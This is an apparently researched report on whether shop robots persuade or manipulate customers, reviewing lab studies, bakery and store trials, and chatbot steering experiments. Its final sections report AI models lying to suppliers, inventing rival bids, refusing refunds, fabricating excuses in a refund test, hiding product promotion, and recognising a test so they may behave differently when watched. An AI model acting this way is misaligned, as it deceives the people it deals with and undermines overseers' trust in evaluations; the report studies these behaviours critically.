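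González-Oliveras and colleagues also tested how people respond when a robot gives wrong information. Each of 22 secondary school students worked through a geometry problem with a Furhat, a talking robot with an expressive face. In the last part, every student produced evidence for the correct solution, but the robot proposed an incorrect one and argued for it. Three students accepted the robot's answer at once, eleven accepted it after a debate, and eight never accepted it.

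Most of the students who accepted the robot's wrong answer had argued with it first. Danaher, in defending robots that feign abilities, assumes that people can test them by interacting with them. In this experiment, further discussion led students away from the right answer more often than it exposed the robot's mistake. A shopper who asks a robot why it recommends a pan could be misled in the same way if the robot has a plausible reply.

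The study had no human tutor or computer screen for comparison, so it doesn't show that the students would have resisted a person. With 22 participants, it also can't establish why some resisted the robot. The researchers suggest explanations for others to test. Students who think they are good at maths may resist more, and those who often use chatbots may resist less. Wrong arguments may also seem more credible if the robot delivers them in a neutral tone and shows no uncertainty. A trader could address this last possibility by having its robot say when an answer is uncertain.

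People may rely on a robot even after it has made mistakes. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, a 2016 paper by Paul Robinette and other researchers at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, tested whether people would follow a robot in a simulated fire. According to CBS News, all the volunteers followed its instructions, however badly it had performed before. The researchers had not expected this. One of them, Alan Wagner, said people seem to believe robots know more about the world than they really do.

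That striking result may not carry over from a fire to a shop. The researchers thought that people saw the robot as an authority and that stress made them more willing to trust it. In simulations without an emergency, people were less likely to trust a faulty robot. A customer who catches a robot giving the wrong price will probably become more careful, but she won't discover many other errors, such as an exaggerated lifespan for a pan's coating, until long after she has bought the product. Wagner (2024) still held in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* that people tend to overtrust robots.

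*Persuasive Social Robots using Reward/Coercion Strategies* (2020) describes an experiment closer to a sale. A robot tried to persuade 90 participants, who were making a real choice, to take a less desirable option over a better one. The preliminary results indicate that it succeeded. People thought the same of the robot whether it used reward or coercion. The experiment compared ways of persuading people, so it doesn't show whether a human or a poster would have done just as well.

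### In the room or on a screen

In an experiment that Haring and colleagues used as a model, people worked with a humanoid robot to move books. The robot was either in the room or on a live video screen. People greeted it and cooperated with it in both cases, but they were more likely to obey an odd request to throw books away when it was in the room. They also kept a greater distance from the robot when it was in the room, so it seems to have affected them more as a social presence.

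Li's *The benefit of being physically present* (2015) surveyed 33 experiments that compared robots with virtual characters or with robots on screens. Robots in the room were more persuasive, and people thought better of them. The survey counted how many results went each way but didn't calculate the average size of the difference, so a very small difference could count as much as a large one.

Haring and colleagues found that having a coach in the room rather than on video had only a weak effect. In their first study, half the participants had a coach in the room and half saw the coach on live video. Counting both robot and human coaches, people continued for an average of 15.6 minutes with the coach in the room and 11.7 minutes with the coach on video. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and became so only after the researchers adjusted for how long people had practised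 beforehand. The number of images people examined didn't differ significantly.

A robot in the room can also use its body to persuade. *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting* reviews earlier studies which found that gaze, gestures and standing close made robots more persuasive. Unlike a smart speaker, a humanoid seller can do all three while it recommends a pan. But there is some evidence that people remember less of a conversation when the robot is in the room, perhaps because its novelty distracts them, so they may also forget a spoken disclosure.

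These experiments mostly compare a robot with an image of a robot, but a shop's alternative to a humanoid might be a tablet with prices, reviews and a comparison of brands. The laboratory results make it plausible that customers would follow a robot's suggestion more often than the same suggestion from a face on the tablet. They provide little evidence on whether a robot would influence customers more than a good comparison table would.

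### Does a more human or taller robot have more influence?

The robots that Haring and colleagues tested differed a lot in how human they looked. On a scale from 0 to 100, Nao scored about 46, Baxter 27 and the modified Roomba less than 1. Yet people didn't comply significantly longer with one than with another. The robots had the same synthetic voice and said the same things, which may have mattered more than their bodies. If so, a trader might influence customers almost as much with a talking box as with a humanoid, and a rule that applied only to human-looking machines wouldn't cover the box.

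No android took part in the study by Haring and colleagues, but they think a fully human-looking machine might obtain as much compliance as their human coach did. Work by Zhou and colleagues offers some indirect support. People found the machine less competent and less likeable than the human when the two looked different, but neither difference was statistically significant when they looked the same. Many of those lookalikes were presumably characters on a screen, so the result may not hold for an android in a shop.

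People tend to comply more with tall people, and Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, tested whether the same applies to robots. They built a service table on wheels that was either 95 or 132 centimetres high. Each of 44 students had finished a task and was waiting alone for course credit when the table rolled in. A tablet on top invited the student to answer 300 questions, with a chance to stop after every 25.

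Seventeen of the 22 people who met the short robot picked up the tablet, as did 15 of the 22 who met the tall one. But people in the short robot's group answered 133 questions on average, compared with 81 in the tall robot's group. The tall robot also made people more uncomfortable, with a discomfort score of 2.7 out of 9 compared with 1.9 for the short one. Height made no difference to how warm or competent the robots seemed.

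The result is barely significant (p = 0.05), and it concerns a mute table that a researcher steered with a PlayStation controller. Earlier research is mixed. People in one study preferred to talk to a robot that didn't reach their eye level, but in other studies people thought taller humanoids were more conscientious. In Haring's second study, people complied with the 1.8-metre Baxter no more than with the small Nao. ASD's half-size robots may have an advantage over taller ones, but the evidence is too weak to rely on.

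Faber's interviews also give an idea of how much novelty matters. None of the participants said they complied because of the robot's features. Many said they liked to help, and some said they were curious. One thought that a robot with a tablet was asking questions, "so why not". A customer who meets her first robot seller may also listen out of curiosity, but by her tenth visit she may walk past it. A single laboratory session can't show whether she would.

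### Robots that can hold a conversation

Most of the robots in these experiments followed a script or had a hidden operator. Haring's robot didn't respond when participants asked a question outside the script. Today's sales robots use language models, so they can answer objections and adapt their arguments to the customer.

In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) connected the robot Pepper to a version of GPT-4 and had it advise 12 people on three decisions. The participants divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects, and 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. After each decision, Pepper argued for whichever option had received the least, and participants could question it before deciding again.

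Participants complied with Pepper in 22 of the 36 attempts, or 61%. Pepper was most successful with food (9 times out of 12) and least successful with charities (6 times). On average, participants gave the neglected option 32% more than before. One woman said that Pepper wasn't persuasive at all because the conversation felt too robotic, even though she had followed its advice all three times. Asking customers whether a robot influenced them may therefore be a poor way to find out.

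The 61% success rate is a poor guide to what would happen in a shop. The charities were imaginary, and Pepper usually asked for small changes, such as moving ten francs from one to another. Agreeing cost the participants nothing, while a better pan might cost a shopper an extra 50 euros. The study did not compare Pepper with a human adviser, a screen or a silent robot, and some people might have changed their minds anyway when given a second chance. The researchers also detected no lasting effect on attitudes, but a trader may not need one, because the influence has to last only until the customer pays.

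The conversations themselves may be a better guide to what happens in a shop. Pepper gave short reasons, praised people whether or not they agreed, and never criticised them harshly. People may be even less likely to notice a misunderstanding when a robot replies fluently than when it nods. Pepper misheard at least part of what people said in 92 of 234 cases (39%). In about two thirds of those cases, its reply suited the conversation anyway and the participant didn't notice.

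The researchers couldn't fully control Pepper either. They had told it to keep trying to persuade people, but twice it made no further attempt, even though the participant had asked for its opinion. Once it carried on after two clear refusals. A trader that tells its robot to stop when a customer refuses should therefore check that it does.

In 2026 the same research group proposed a theory of what makes such machines persuasive. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, call it the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model. The theory starts with the information that the machine's owner gives it:

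- Self-knowledge is what the machine has been told about its own role, personality and abilities. For the pan seller, this could be an instruction to act as a cheerful cookery expert.
- User-knowledge is information about the person, such as her budget, her diet or what she said last time.
- Context-knowledge is everything else that bears on the situation, including facts about the pans and about how to persuade people.

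According to the model, this knowledge shapes what the machine says and how it says it, which affects what people think of the machine and its message. Both opinions help determine whether people's feelings, beliefs or behaviour change. Other factors also matter, such as the machine's body, the difficulty of the task and who else is present.

The first test of the model used an online GPT-4 chat agent, not a robot. The researchers had 113 people make decisions about fitness, nutrition and investment with the agent. They varied what the agent knew and measured how far people changed their decisions to follow its advice. User-knowledge and context-knowledge made it more persuasive. Self-knowledge, in this case an assertive and outgoing personality, had no significant effect, though the test may have been too small to detect one. The researchers also left out one step of their model because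 they had no reliable way to measure how the agent's behaviour changed.

Even so, the result probably applies to robots that sell things, since the same kind of language model supplies their words. ASD's robots collect information about customers by asking them opening questions. All 12 people in the Pepper experiment thought the robot would be more persuasive if it knew more about them. In the online test, the agent's information included a measure of how readily each person conformed to others, which a shop has no obvious honest reason to use.

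Vonschallen and colleagues suggest that restricting the information a machine has about people and their situation could help prevent manipulation. But agents without enough context-knowledge sometimes made up facts in the online test, so a shop robot with less information about pans might mislead customers more. It would be safer to give the robot accurate product information and limit the information it gets about the customer.

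## Do robots in shops sell more?

Field experiments show that robots make more people stop at a shop, but the evidence that robots increase sales is much weaker. People who enjoy talking to a robot may still leave without buying. The most encouraging sales results come from bakeries where a hidden person spoke for the robot.

### The bedding store

Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *From Metrics to Meaning*, put Sota, a childlike humanoid robot 28 centimetres tall, at the entrance of a Japanese store that sells mattresses and pillows. A language model from the GPT-4 family generated its replies. Over 12 days, the researchers alternated between no robot, the robot alone, and the robot on a display stand with a sample pillow in front of it, with four days for each arrangement.

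With no robot, 0.73% of passers-by stopped, and 11.56% of those bought something. With the robot, 1.50% stopped and 5.49% of those bought. With the robot and the stand, 2.48% stopped and 2.62% of those bought. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all passers-by who stopped and bought:

- No robot: 0.73% × 11.56% = 0.084%
- Robot: 1.50% × 5.49% = 0.082%
- Robot and stand: 2.48% × 2.62% = 0.065%

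The robot and stand more than tripled the number of people who stopped, but purchases didn't rise. The drop to 0.065% was not statistically significant, so the stand may not have reduced sales either.

Converting the percentages back into numbers shows where the store lost people. The researchers counted a family or other group as one passer-by.

| | No robot | Robot | Robot and stand |
|---|---|---|---|
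| Groups that passed | 20,180 | 21,938 | 20,035 |
| Stopped | 147 | 328 | 497 |
| Met a clerk who approached them | 29 | 44 | 24 |
| Went into the store | 47 | 66 | 47 |
| Had a guided trial or explanation inside | 27 | 20 | 20 |
| Bought something | 17 | 18 | 13 |

With the robot alone, more groups went in than usual, but clerks guided fewer groups through the products. With the stand, more than three times as many groups stopped as with no robot, but clerks approached fewer groups.

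In interviews, six staff members explained why. They didn't like to interrupt a customer who was talking to the robot, and its pauses and mishearings made it hard to tell when a conversation had finished. Some waited until a child had grown tired of the robot. They also became less keen to approach people once they realised many had come only for the robot. Song and colleagues think the stand made this worse by creating a separate stage at the door, where people could touch a pillow, satisfy their curiosity and leave.

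The robot mostly attracted children. Groups of children without an adult rose from about 4 (2.72% of the groups that stopped) with no robot to 95 (28.96%) with the robot and 200 (40.24%) with the robot and stand. Groups of adults without children fell from about 112 with no robot to 81 with the robot and 89 with the robot and stand. One clerk said "children don't buy beds", and the manager said the store didn't want child traffic.

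Children explain only part of the result, though. Among groups with at least one adult, the share that bought something still falls from about 12% to 8% and then 4%. Many parents had presumably stopped because their children wanted to see the robot. The manager also doubted that the robot could talk smoothly enough to sell goods costing 400,000 to 500,000 yen (roughly $2,600 to $3,300).

The experiment can't rule out a real effect on sales, because only 48 groups bought anything. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that the robot alone could have halved purchases per passer-by or nearly doubled them. The figures also seem to leave out customers who walked in without stopping, and they count a pillow and a mattress equally.

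### Bread, with a person behind the robot

Sota did better in an Osaka bakery where two women secretly spoke for a pair of these robots in July 2021. Song and colleagues found that average daily sales were 138.74% of the previous year's on the eight days with robots. On the three days without them, the figure was 112.90%, close to the bakery's trend in June. The number of customers rose by about 16% on both kinds of day, so the difference came from how much each customer spent.

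That is a large increase, but the robots worked Thursday to Sunday, and the days without them were Monday to Wednesday. Comparing sales with the previous year's accounts for the usual gap between weekdays and weekends, but not for any change in that gap from one year to the next. The bakery had also prepared to double its supply of the six breads the robots recommended, which would have raised sales of any that normally ran out.

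The leftovers are better evidence that the robots influenced what people chose. On days with robots, an average of 3.0 recommended breads were left at closing time, compared with 7.6 on days without. For other breads, the averages were 2.3 and 2.4.

As in the bedding store, the robot at the entrance attracted attention but didn't increase the number of customers. Of the people who stopped at it, 16.53% went into the bakery, compared with 4.33% of all passers-by. Many of those who stopped may have been going in anyway, so the difference doesn't show that the robot drew them in. The robot inside probably produced most of the extra sales.

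How the robot inside the shop talked may also have mattered. In video of 380 customers, telling people to look at a bread or put it on their tray went with more purchases. Each extra second of this multiplied the odds of buying a recommended bread by 1.83, while describing the bread had no detectable effect. This is surprising because people in the laboratory soon stopped listening to robots that merely insisted. But the robot's operator chose whom to instruct and for how long, and she may have spent more time on customers who already seemed interested.

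A trial in two other bakeries in April 2022 was less favourable to robots that work alone. *Influence of collaborative customer service by service robots and clerks* measured the recommended breads as a share of all breads sold. In the bakery where the robot worked alone, the share was 15.5% with it off and 14.5% with it on, which is no real difference. In the other bakery, clerks chatted with the robot and repeated its recommendations, and the share rose from 7.1% to 8.6%.

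The clerks may have made the robot more persuasive, or customers may have listened to the clerks instead. The time of day could also explain some of the difference, since the robots were always off in the early morning and the evening. *Influence of collaborative customer service* acknowledges that it had no earlier sales data to check this. Customers may also have bought the recommended breads in place of others, so the larger share for those breads doesn't mean that the bakery sold more bread overall.

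### Whether the novelty wears off

If curiosity drives these results, they should fade as customers get used to the robot. In *New Comer in the Bakery Store*, Song, Baba and colleagues (2024) kept a Sota in the Osaka bakery two days a week for six months. A voice actor again spoke for it, though customers were meant to think it was autonomous. The researchers asked 378 customers, once each, how often they had met the robot and whether they had bought a bread it recommended.

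Among people who visited every week, 8.33% of those meeting the robot for the first time had bought one, compared with 33.33% of those who had met it two or three times and 47.83% of those who had met it more often. Among less frequent visitors, the figure was around 26% however often they had met it.

This suggests that a robot's influence on regular customers can grow. However, the researchers compared different people rather than following the same customers over time. Regulars who liked the robot may have been more likely to visit on its days, while those who disliked it may have stayed away. The study also had no comparison with days without the robot, so we can't tell how many of these customers would have bought the same bread anyway.

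The robot was useful in ways that had little to do with persuasion. It explained the confusing rules of the bakery's evening sale, and staff said that fewer customers then brought the wrong bread to the till. It also entertained children while their parents shopped. But some children asked their parents to buy a bread that the robot had praised, then went back to tell the robot that they had it. Children may therefore have a lot of influence over small purchases such as a bun.

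### More robots, or a different one

A second robot may help if it supports the first. In Song, Baba and colleagues' *Out for In!* (2023), a robot outside a bakery promoted the one inside, and customers bought more than when the inside robot worked alone. The increase could have come simply from having two robots, so the follow-up, *Wingman-Leader Recommendation* (Song, Baba and colleagues, 2024), compared two robots that used this strategy with two that didn't. The cooperating pair sold more. Neither result shows whether a robot would sell more than another human member of staff.

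Robots have sold other cheap goods too. *Teleoperated Robot Sells Toothbrush in a Shopping Mall* (Song, Baba and colleagues, 2021) tested a robot with a remote operator, and *Influence of collaborative customer service* describes the sale as successful. But that doesn't show that the robot sold more toothbrushes than a shelf would have.

*From stopping to shopping* (Brengman, De Gauquier and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that a robot can sell more than a screen. It compared Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, with a tablet kiosk outside an airport chocolate shop. Passers-by touched Pepper's screen 26 times as often as the kiosk's, and those interactions lasted almost 50% longer. More people also went into the shop, and customers made more purchases and spent more on the days when Pepper was there.

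People easily walk past a kiosk, so the figure of 26 mostly reflects how little attention the kiosk got. The higher spending is more interesting because it differs from the bedding store's result. Chocolate is cheap enough for a traveller to buy on impulse, but a robot's greeting leads few people to buy a mattress.

Attention alone can also be a misleading measure of success. In Okafuji, Ozaki and colleagues' *Behavioral assessment of a humanoid robot when attracting pedestrians in a mall* (2021), a Sota robot tried to stop people among more than 65,000 pedestrians. It greeted them, danced, or acted as though it had a headache and muttered that it was in trouble. The feigned trouble stopped the most people and kept them longest, and it beat all four human advertisers who tried the same job. The researchers didn't measure sales, so the trial provides no evidence that pretending to be unwell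 increases them.

### The android that sold shirts

The robot closest in size and looks to a human salesperson is Minami, a female android that worked in an Osaka department store. In its first trial, which Watanabe, Ogawa and Ishiguro describe in *Minami-chan* (2016), it sold about 430,000 yen's worth of goods in ten days. Later researchers differ on how it compared with human staff. Song and colleagues say that it served nearly twice as many customers as a human clerk, while *Influence of collaborative customer service* says that it sold about twice as much as the average salesperson. These claims aren't equivalent, since serving more customers doesn't guarantee more sales.

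In a later trial, an android served 295 customers in 13 days and sold 34 men's shirts for a total of 610,000 yen (Watanabe, Ogawa and Ishiguro, *A touch display dialog system with an android in sales situation*, 2016). Only five of the 24 saleswomen on the same floor sold more. The android couldn't move around and had about a tenth as many products to offer as they did.

This is probably the most impressive sales figure in the research, but it is weak evidence of the android's conversational ability. Customers chose replies on a touch screen, which read them aloud, instead of speaking to the android themselves. When the android asked whether a customer liked a shirt, the screen offered only one reply, "Yes, I like it". When it was time to decide, the screen offered several replies that all meant yes. At other times the screen played a customer's line without waiting for a choice, for example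 to say how much they were enjoying the conversation.

At least 261 of the 295 customers left without buying a shirt, so the screen didn't force anyone to buy. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the recommendations, the steering or the shirts led to the sales. Curiosity probably helped too. ANZ Bluenotes' *Beep. Are you being served?* (2015) describes what seems to be the same trial, with a sales target of 500,000 yen. It suggests that "at least an android would tell them the honest truth", though the columnist may not have known about the buttons.

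### Who paid for the research

Most of this evidence comes from one network of researchers. Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University, a leading inventor of androids, co-authored every Japanese study described here. The Japanese internet company CyberAgent employs many of his co-authors, including four of the five people who ran the bedding store study.

The Japan Science and Technology Agency, a public funder, supported that study and the July 2021 bakery experiment through its Moonshot programme. The researchers behind Minami belonged to ERATO, another of the agency's projects. CyberAgent paid for the 2022 trial in two bakeries and employed three of the paper's five authors, who declared this and stated that the company, as funder, had no role in the design or analysis.

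People who develop shop robots have an interest in finding that the robots work. The same network also published the disappointing result from the bedding store, which is somewhat reassuring. Pepper's success outside the chocolate shop is useful evidence partly because a different group of researchers reported it.

### What about the new humanoids?

None of these experiments used a full-size robot that composed its own side of a spoken conversation. Minami was full-size but relied on buttons, the bakery robots relied on human operators, and the bedding robot used a language model but was only 28 centimetres tall.

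A larger body might attract different customers. The bedding store's manager wanted the robot at a height of 150 to 160 centimetres, so adults could talk to it comfortably and children would be less likely to take over. A humanoid like Chery's Mornine would not need a stand. Faster and more accurate speech might also make it easier for clerks to join in, though a robot that talks well could keep customers at the door even longer.

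The carmaker's problem may be closer to the bedding store's than to the bakery's, because a car is expensive and a human usually has to close the sale. Song and colleagues recommend that the robot clearly hand customers over to a clerk, for example by saying "A clerk will assist you now". They mention earlier research in which calling a clerk annoyed some customers, so the carmaker would need to test even a clear handover.

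ASD's claim that its robots raised sales comes from the company's own account of a three-day broadcast promotion. Its figures amount to only about one code scan for every two customers, and a scan isn't a purchase. The bedding store shows that interest and sales can differ widely. To separate the robots' effect from the promotion's, ASD would need to compare total takings at stores with robots and at similar stores with the same broadcast and discounts but no robots, preferably over several months.

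For now, a trader can reasonably expect a robot to draw a crowd, and there is some evidence that a robot inside the shop can influence which cheap goods people choose. These experiments leave open whether a full-size humanoid that converses well can persuade adults to spend more on a pan or a car.

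## How could a robot seller manipulate a customer?

A robot seller can use most of a human salesperson's tricks and some of its own, such as using a camera to recognise last month's customers. Experiments show clearly that chatbots can steer shoppers towards a product. The evidence is weaker for tricks that need a body, such as looking sad or standing too close, because most of the experiments on them didn't measure purchases.

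### Where persuasion ends

Persuasion gives a customer reasons, while manipulation bypasses or exploits her judgement. In the pan shop, the same wish to sell can lead to either:

| Persuasion | Manipulation |
|---|---|
| The robot says, truthfully, that the steel pan is heavier but will outlast the non-stick one. | The robot droops its head and sighs when the customer turns to leave. |
| A screen shows everyone how many pans are left. | The robot mentions the last two pans only when its camera detects hesitation. |
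| "You have an induction hob, so this pan won't work for you." | "You said you worry about your children's health. Are you sure about the cheap one?" |
| "The shop earns more on this brand, but I think it suits you." | The robot praises the favoured brand and finds a small fault in every other pan. |

Each example on the left helps the customer decide which pan to buy. The robot's drooping head gives no information about the pans. It makes leaving unpleasant, and the customer can end that feeling by buying something.

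To tell whether a robot is manipulating a customer, it is probably better to ask whether what influences her has any bearing on whether the product is good for her than whether the influence would still work if the robot explained it. Cooking for six is a relevant reason to buy a large pan, but a robot's drooping to make her feel bad about leaving is not. Explaining the droop ought to ruin its effect, but it might not, because a trick can work on someone who knows it is a trick. People in Saunderson's experiments knew that the robot had no feelings and still gave in to its emotional appeals.

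That question has awkward cases too. A warm greeting has no bearing on the pan, yet nobody wants to ban politeness. Unlike the sigh, though, a greeting doesn't punish the customer for saying no. Many sales techniques fall between the two. Dickinson worries that a vague ban on manipulation would catch truthful but very persuasive offers, and that worry applies to most of these techniques.

Vonschallen and colleagues use a related distinction from psychology in their theory of persuasive machines. According to the elaboration likelihood model, people who have the time and motivation think about a seller's arguments (the central route). Otherwise they rely on surface cues, such as how attractive the speaker is or how many arguments they hear (the peripheral route). A customer with ninety seconds and a restless child will mostly use the peripheral route. Relying on cues can be reasonable, as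 when a customer trusts a knowledgeable clerk, but it becomes a mistake when the seller fakes the cue or rushes the customer.

### Sad faces and small bodies

A robot can feign an emotion so that the customer stays or buys to make it feel better. Researchers have shown that feigned emotion affects behaviour, through emotional appeals in Saunderson's experiment and a feigned headache that stopped pedestrians in a Japanese mall. But neither tested selling, since the first was about helping with a task and the second about attracting attention. People also feel less guilt towards machines than towards humans, so a robot that feigns sadness may be better at delaying customers than at selling to them.

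Language models make emotional appeals easier to produce, because nobody has to write them in advance. The testing company Vals AI asked six AI assistants to recover £350 for a train ticket after the claims deadline, with simulated recipients answering their emails (*How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 told five organisations about the illness of the user's mother and falsely claimed that it explained the late request. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the user couldn't complete a bank's identity checks. These assistants were acting for a customer, but a model working for a shop could presumably use a customer's own worries to sell to her.

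A robot's emotional displays may also be unplanned. Vonschallen and colleagues note that a language model's personality is less consistent than a person's and can shift during a conversation. They warn that a sudden change could seem manipulative. For example, a robot that is cheerful until the customer says no and then turns cold would put pressure on her, even if the trader had never asked for that behavior.

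Cuteness is a less obvious form of influence. Large eyes, a small body and a childlike voice make a machine seem harmless, so people may be more patient with it and tell it more. The evidence from robots is only suggestive. People confided in Boxie and in the Osaka bakery's childlike robots, but neither trial compared a cute robot with a plain one that did the same job, and the bakery's customers may have chatted simply because talking robots were new to them.

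### A camera and a memory

A robot that reads faces and voices could wait until a customer looks doubtful, then offer a discount or mention that only two pans are left. Human clerks do this all the time. In a sense the Osaka bakery's robots did too, since their human operators could see the customers, but that trial can't show how much the timing mattered.

The argument that software could manipulate customers by observing them itself is mainly theoretical. Vonschallen and colleagues expect that a machine with information about a person's emotional state, from her face or voice, could respond with more apparent empathy and so win more trust. They add that the machine must be able to detect the emotion. That is harder in a noisy shop than in a laboratory, and a customer who frowns at a price tag may only be having trouble reading it.

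The bigger difference from a human clerk may be how the seller learns. A clerk slowly finds out which remark works on a customer with a given expression. With a hundred robots like ASD's, a developer could try different remarks on customers who look hesitant, compare the resulting code scans and install the best remark on every robot by the following week. Each customer would then face a sales technique the developer had already tested on thousands of others.

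A robot that remembers a returning customer can tailor its influence to her. It could save her from having to say again that she has an induction hob, or it could mention her children again because she gave in last time it did. The evidence that personal information makes a machine more persuasive comes mainly from chatbots, including the online test of the Vonschallen group's theory, and mostly concerns what the machine knows during a single conversation.

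The best evidence on people who have used a chatbot for longer is less alarming. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had people use a chatbot for four weeks before it began to argue against their views. Participants who already used AI could import their preferences from their old assistant. Their trust in the new chatbot rose over the month, but the hidden persuasion that followed had very little effect. People who had trusted the chatbot beforehand moved slightly more than those who hadn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

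### In the way, and at a child's height

Unlike a chatbot, a robot can stand between a customer and the door. Earlier studies found that robots were more persuasive when they stood close, but standing even closer or blocking the aisle might not sell more. A robot that is in the way could drive customers out of the shop, or make them buy something cheap to get past. The laboratory studies of distance don't show which is more likely.

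A robot may also block a customer's way by accident. ASD's robots lead customers to the shelf through narrow aisles, so a robot that stops in front of the pan it recommends and waits for an answer blocks the aisle. A customer in a wheelchair would find it especially hard to get around.

A robot can also influence children, who then persuade their parents to buy. This has already happened in the Osaka bakery, though only with bread. Young children conform to robots in ways that adults don't, so a robot that addressed them by name at a toy counter would be exploiting a known weakness. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, suggest that regulators consider completely banning talking AI toys that advertise to children. Attracting children doesn't always lead to sales, however.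 In the bedding store, they crowded round the robot, but mattress sales did not rise.

### Steering towards one brand

The evidence is strongest for the least dramatic technique, in which a trader tells the language model which product to favour and the model does so while advising the customer. All of this evidence comes from chatbots.

Werner and colleagues had people choose between two products after talking to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4. The researchers had secretly told the assistant to favour one product without lying. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product, and 39% didn't notice any steering. Noticing the steering gave little protection, because the assistant also changed the choices of people who had noticed it.

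The purchase was hypothetical, and GPT-4 is now an old model. In early 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reported a larger, more realistic experiment with more worrying results in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500, on the understanding that they would receive it. Software picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so those books were no better on average than the others. Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to one of five language models.

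The last column in the table combines whether people noticed any promotion with whether they could name the promoted books. Someone who noticed nothing scored zero.

| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
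| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Talking to a chatbot instead of searching made little difference by itself, so the effect came from instructing the chatbot to promote the books. The labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. The chatbot's promotion was less effective when it was hidden, but it still worked much better than putting the sponsored books at the top of a list.

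The models rarely invented anything. They praised almost every sponsored book lavishly, but participants were most likely to choose one when the model attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. Participants also chose sponsored books more often when the model fitted the description to their tastes. Salvi and colleagues didn't vary these techniques separately, so some of them may just be common in conversations with people who are easy to persuade. Still, a trader who checked only for false statements would miss most of what these models did.

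The harm to participants is less clear. They could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom a chatbot had steered kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. A reader steered from one decent novel to another loses very little, but a customer steered to a pan with a poor coating or a car with an expensive loan could lose much more, and may not find out for years.

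A robot seller might steer customers as well as the chatbots did, since it would probably use the same kind of model. One of the five models in the experiment came from DeepSeek, which also supplies one of the two models in Chery's robot Mornine, and the five didn't differ significantly in how well they steered people. But the chatbots controlled which books appeared on the screen, while a shopper can see the whole shelf of pans and pick up the one the robot didn't mention. The robot might compensate by leading her to the part of the shelf with the pan it is promoting.

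### What language models do for profit

In those experiments, researchers told the models to favour a product. A model might also become less honest if its developer trains it on sales results. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches for electronic goods from Amazon, and simulated customers picked the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning pitches and, in one version, also on the customers' comments. Another model checked the new pitches against the product descriptions.

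Training raised the share of pitches that misrepresented the product from 0.91% to as much as 1.43% for Qwen, and from 2.28% to as much as 2.60% for Llama. The increase for Qwen is 57% in relative terms, but only about five more misleading pitches per thousand. The models misrepresented products despite instructions to stick to the truth.

A trader may get more false claims from sales training without getting more sales. The sales figures fit poorly with the paper's title, which suggests a bargain that trades honesty for higher sales. Qwen's misrepresentation rose most under a training method that hardly improved its pitches, with a gain of 0.08 percentage points over an even contest. Llama's pitches improved by about six points, and real people also preferred them, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The result matters for ASD, which judged its robots partly on code scans, but both models are tiny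 by the standards of late 2026, and the study can't show how a current one would respond.

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in business, gives more recent models a profit motive without training them. It puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine for a year and scores it on the money in its account at the end. The model emails suppliers, sets prices and deals with complaints. The designers explained in a talk at the AI Engineer conference that they create incentives but don't push the model into misbehaving. The benchmark tests honesty in business rather than sales talk, since the model doesn't persuade anyone to buy a drink.

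Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that it had been paying the lower amounts. The table combines these findings with TechRepublic's account of Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

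| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival bids and ignored complaints that called for refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

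The five models lied mostly to suppliers. Customers suffered mainly when they wanted refunds, because by then a shop has already been paid and has the least to gain from treating them well. The most honest model made the most money. Five models are too few to prove that honesty raises profits, but they show that a trader can get a profitable model without accepting a dishonest one.

Results like these go out of date within months, and newer models aren't always more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that three earlier Claude models had lied about paying refunds, while Opus 4.8's only remaining misconduct was some price-fixing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then found that a later Claude model was again inventing a competing quote. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a clean record, but the later GPT-6 Sol lied. A trader who updates the model in its robots can't assume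 that the new one will be as honest.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, which finished twelfth, recognised that it was in Andon Labs' simulation and recalled details from the paper about it. It took customers' complaints for exam questions and suspected that its trading partners were fake. A model that suspects its customers aren't real may treat them better or worse than it would treat real ones, so a good score is only moderately reassuring.

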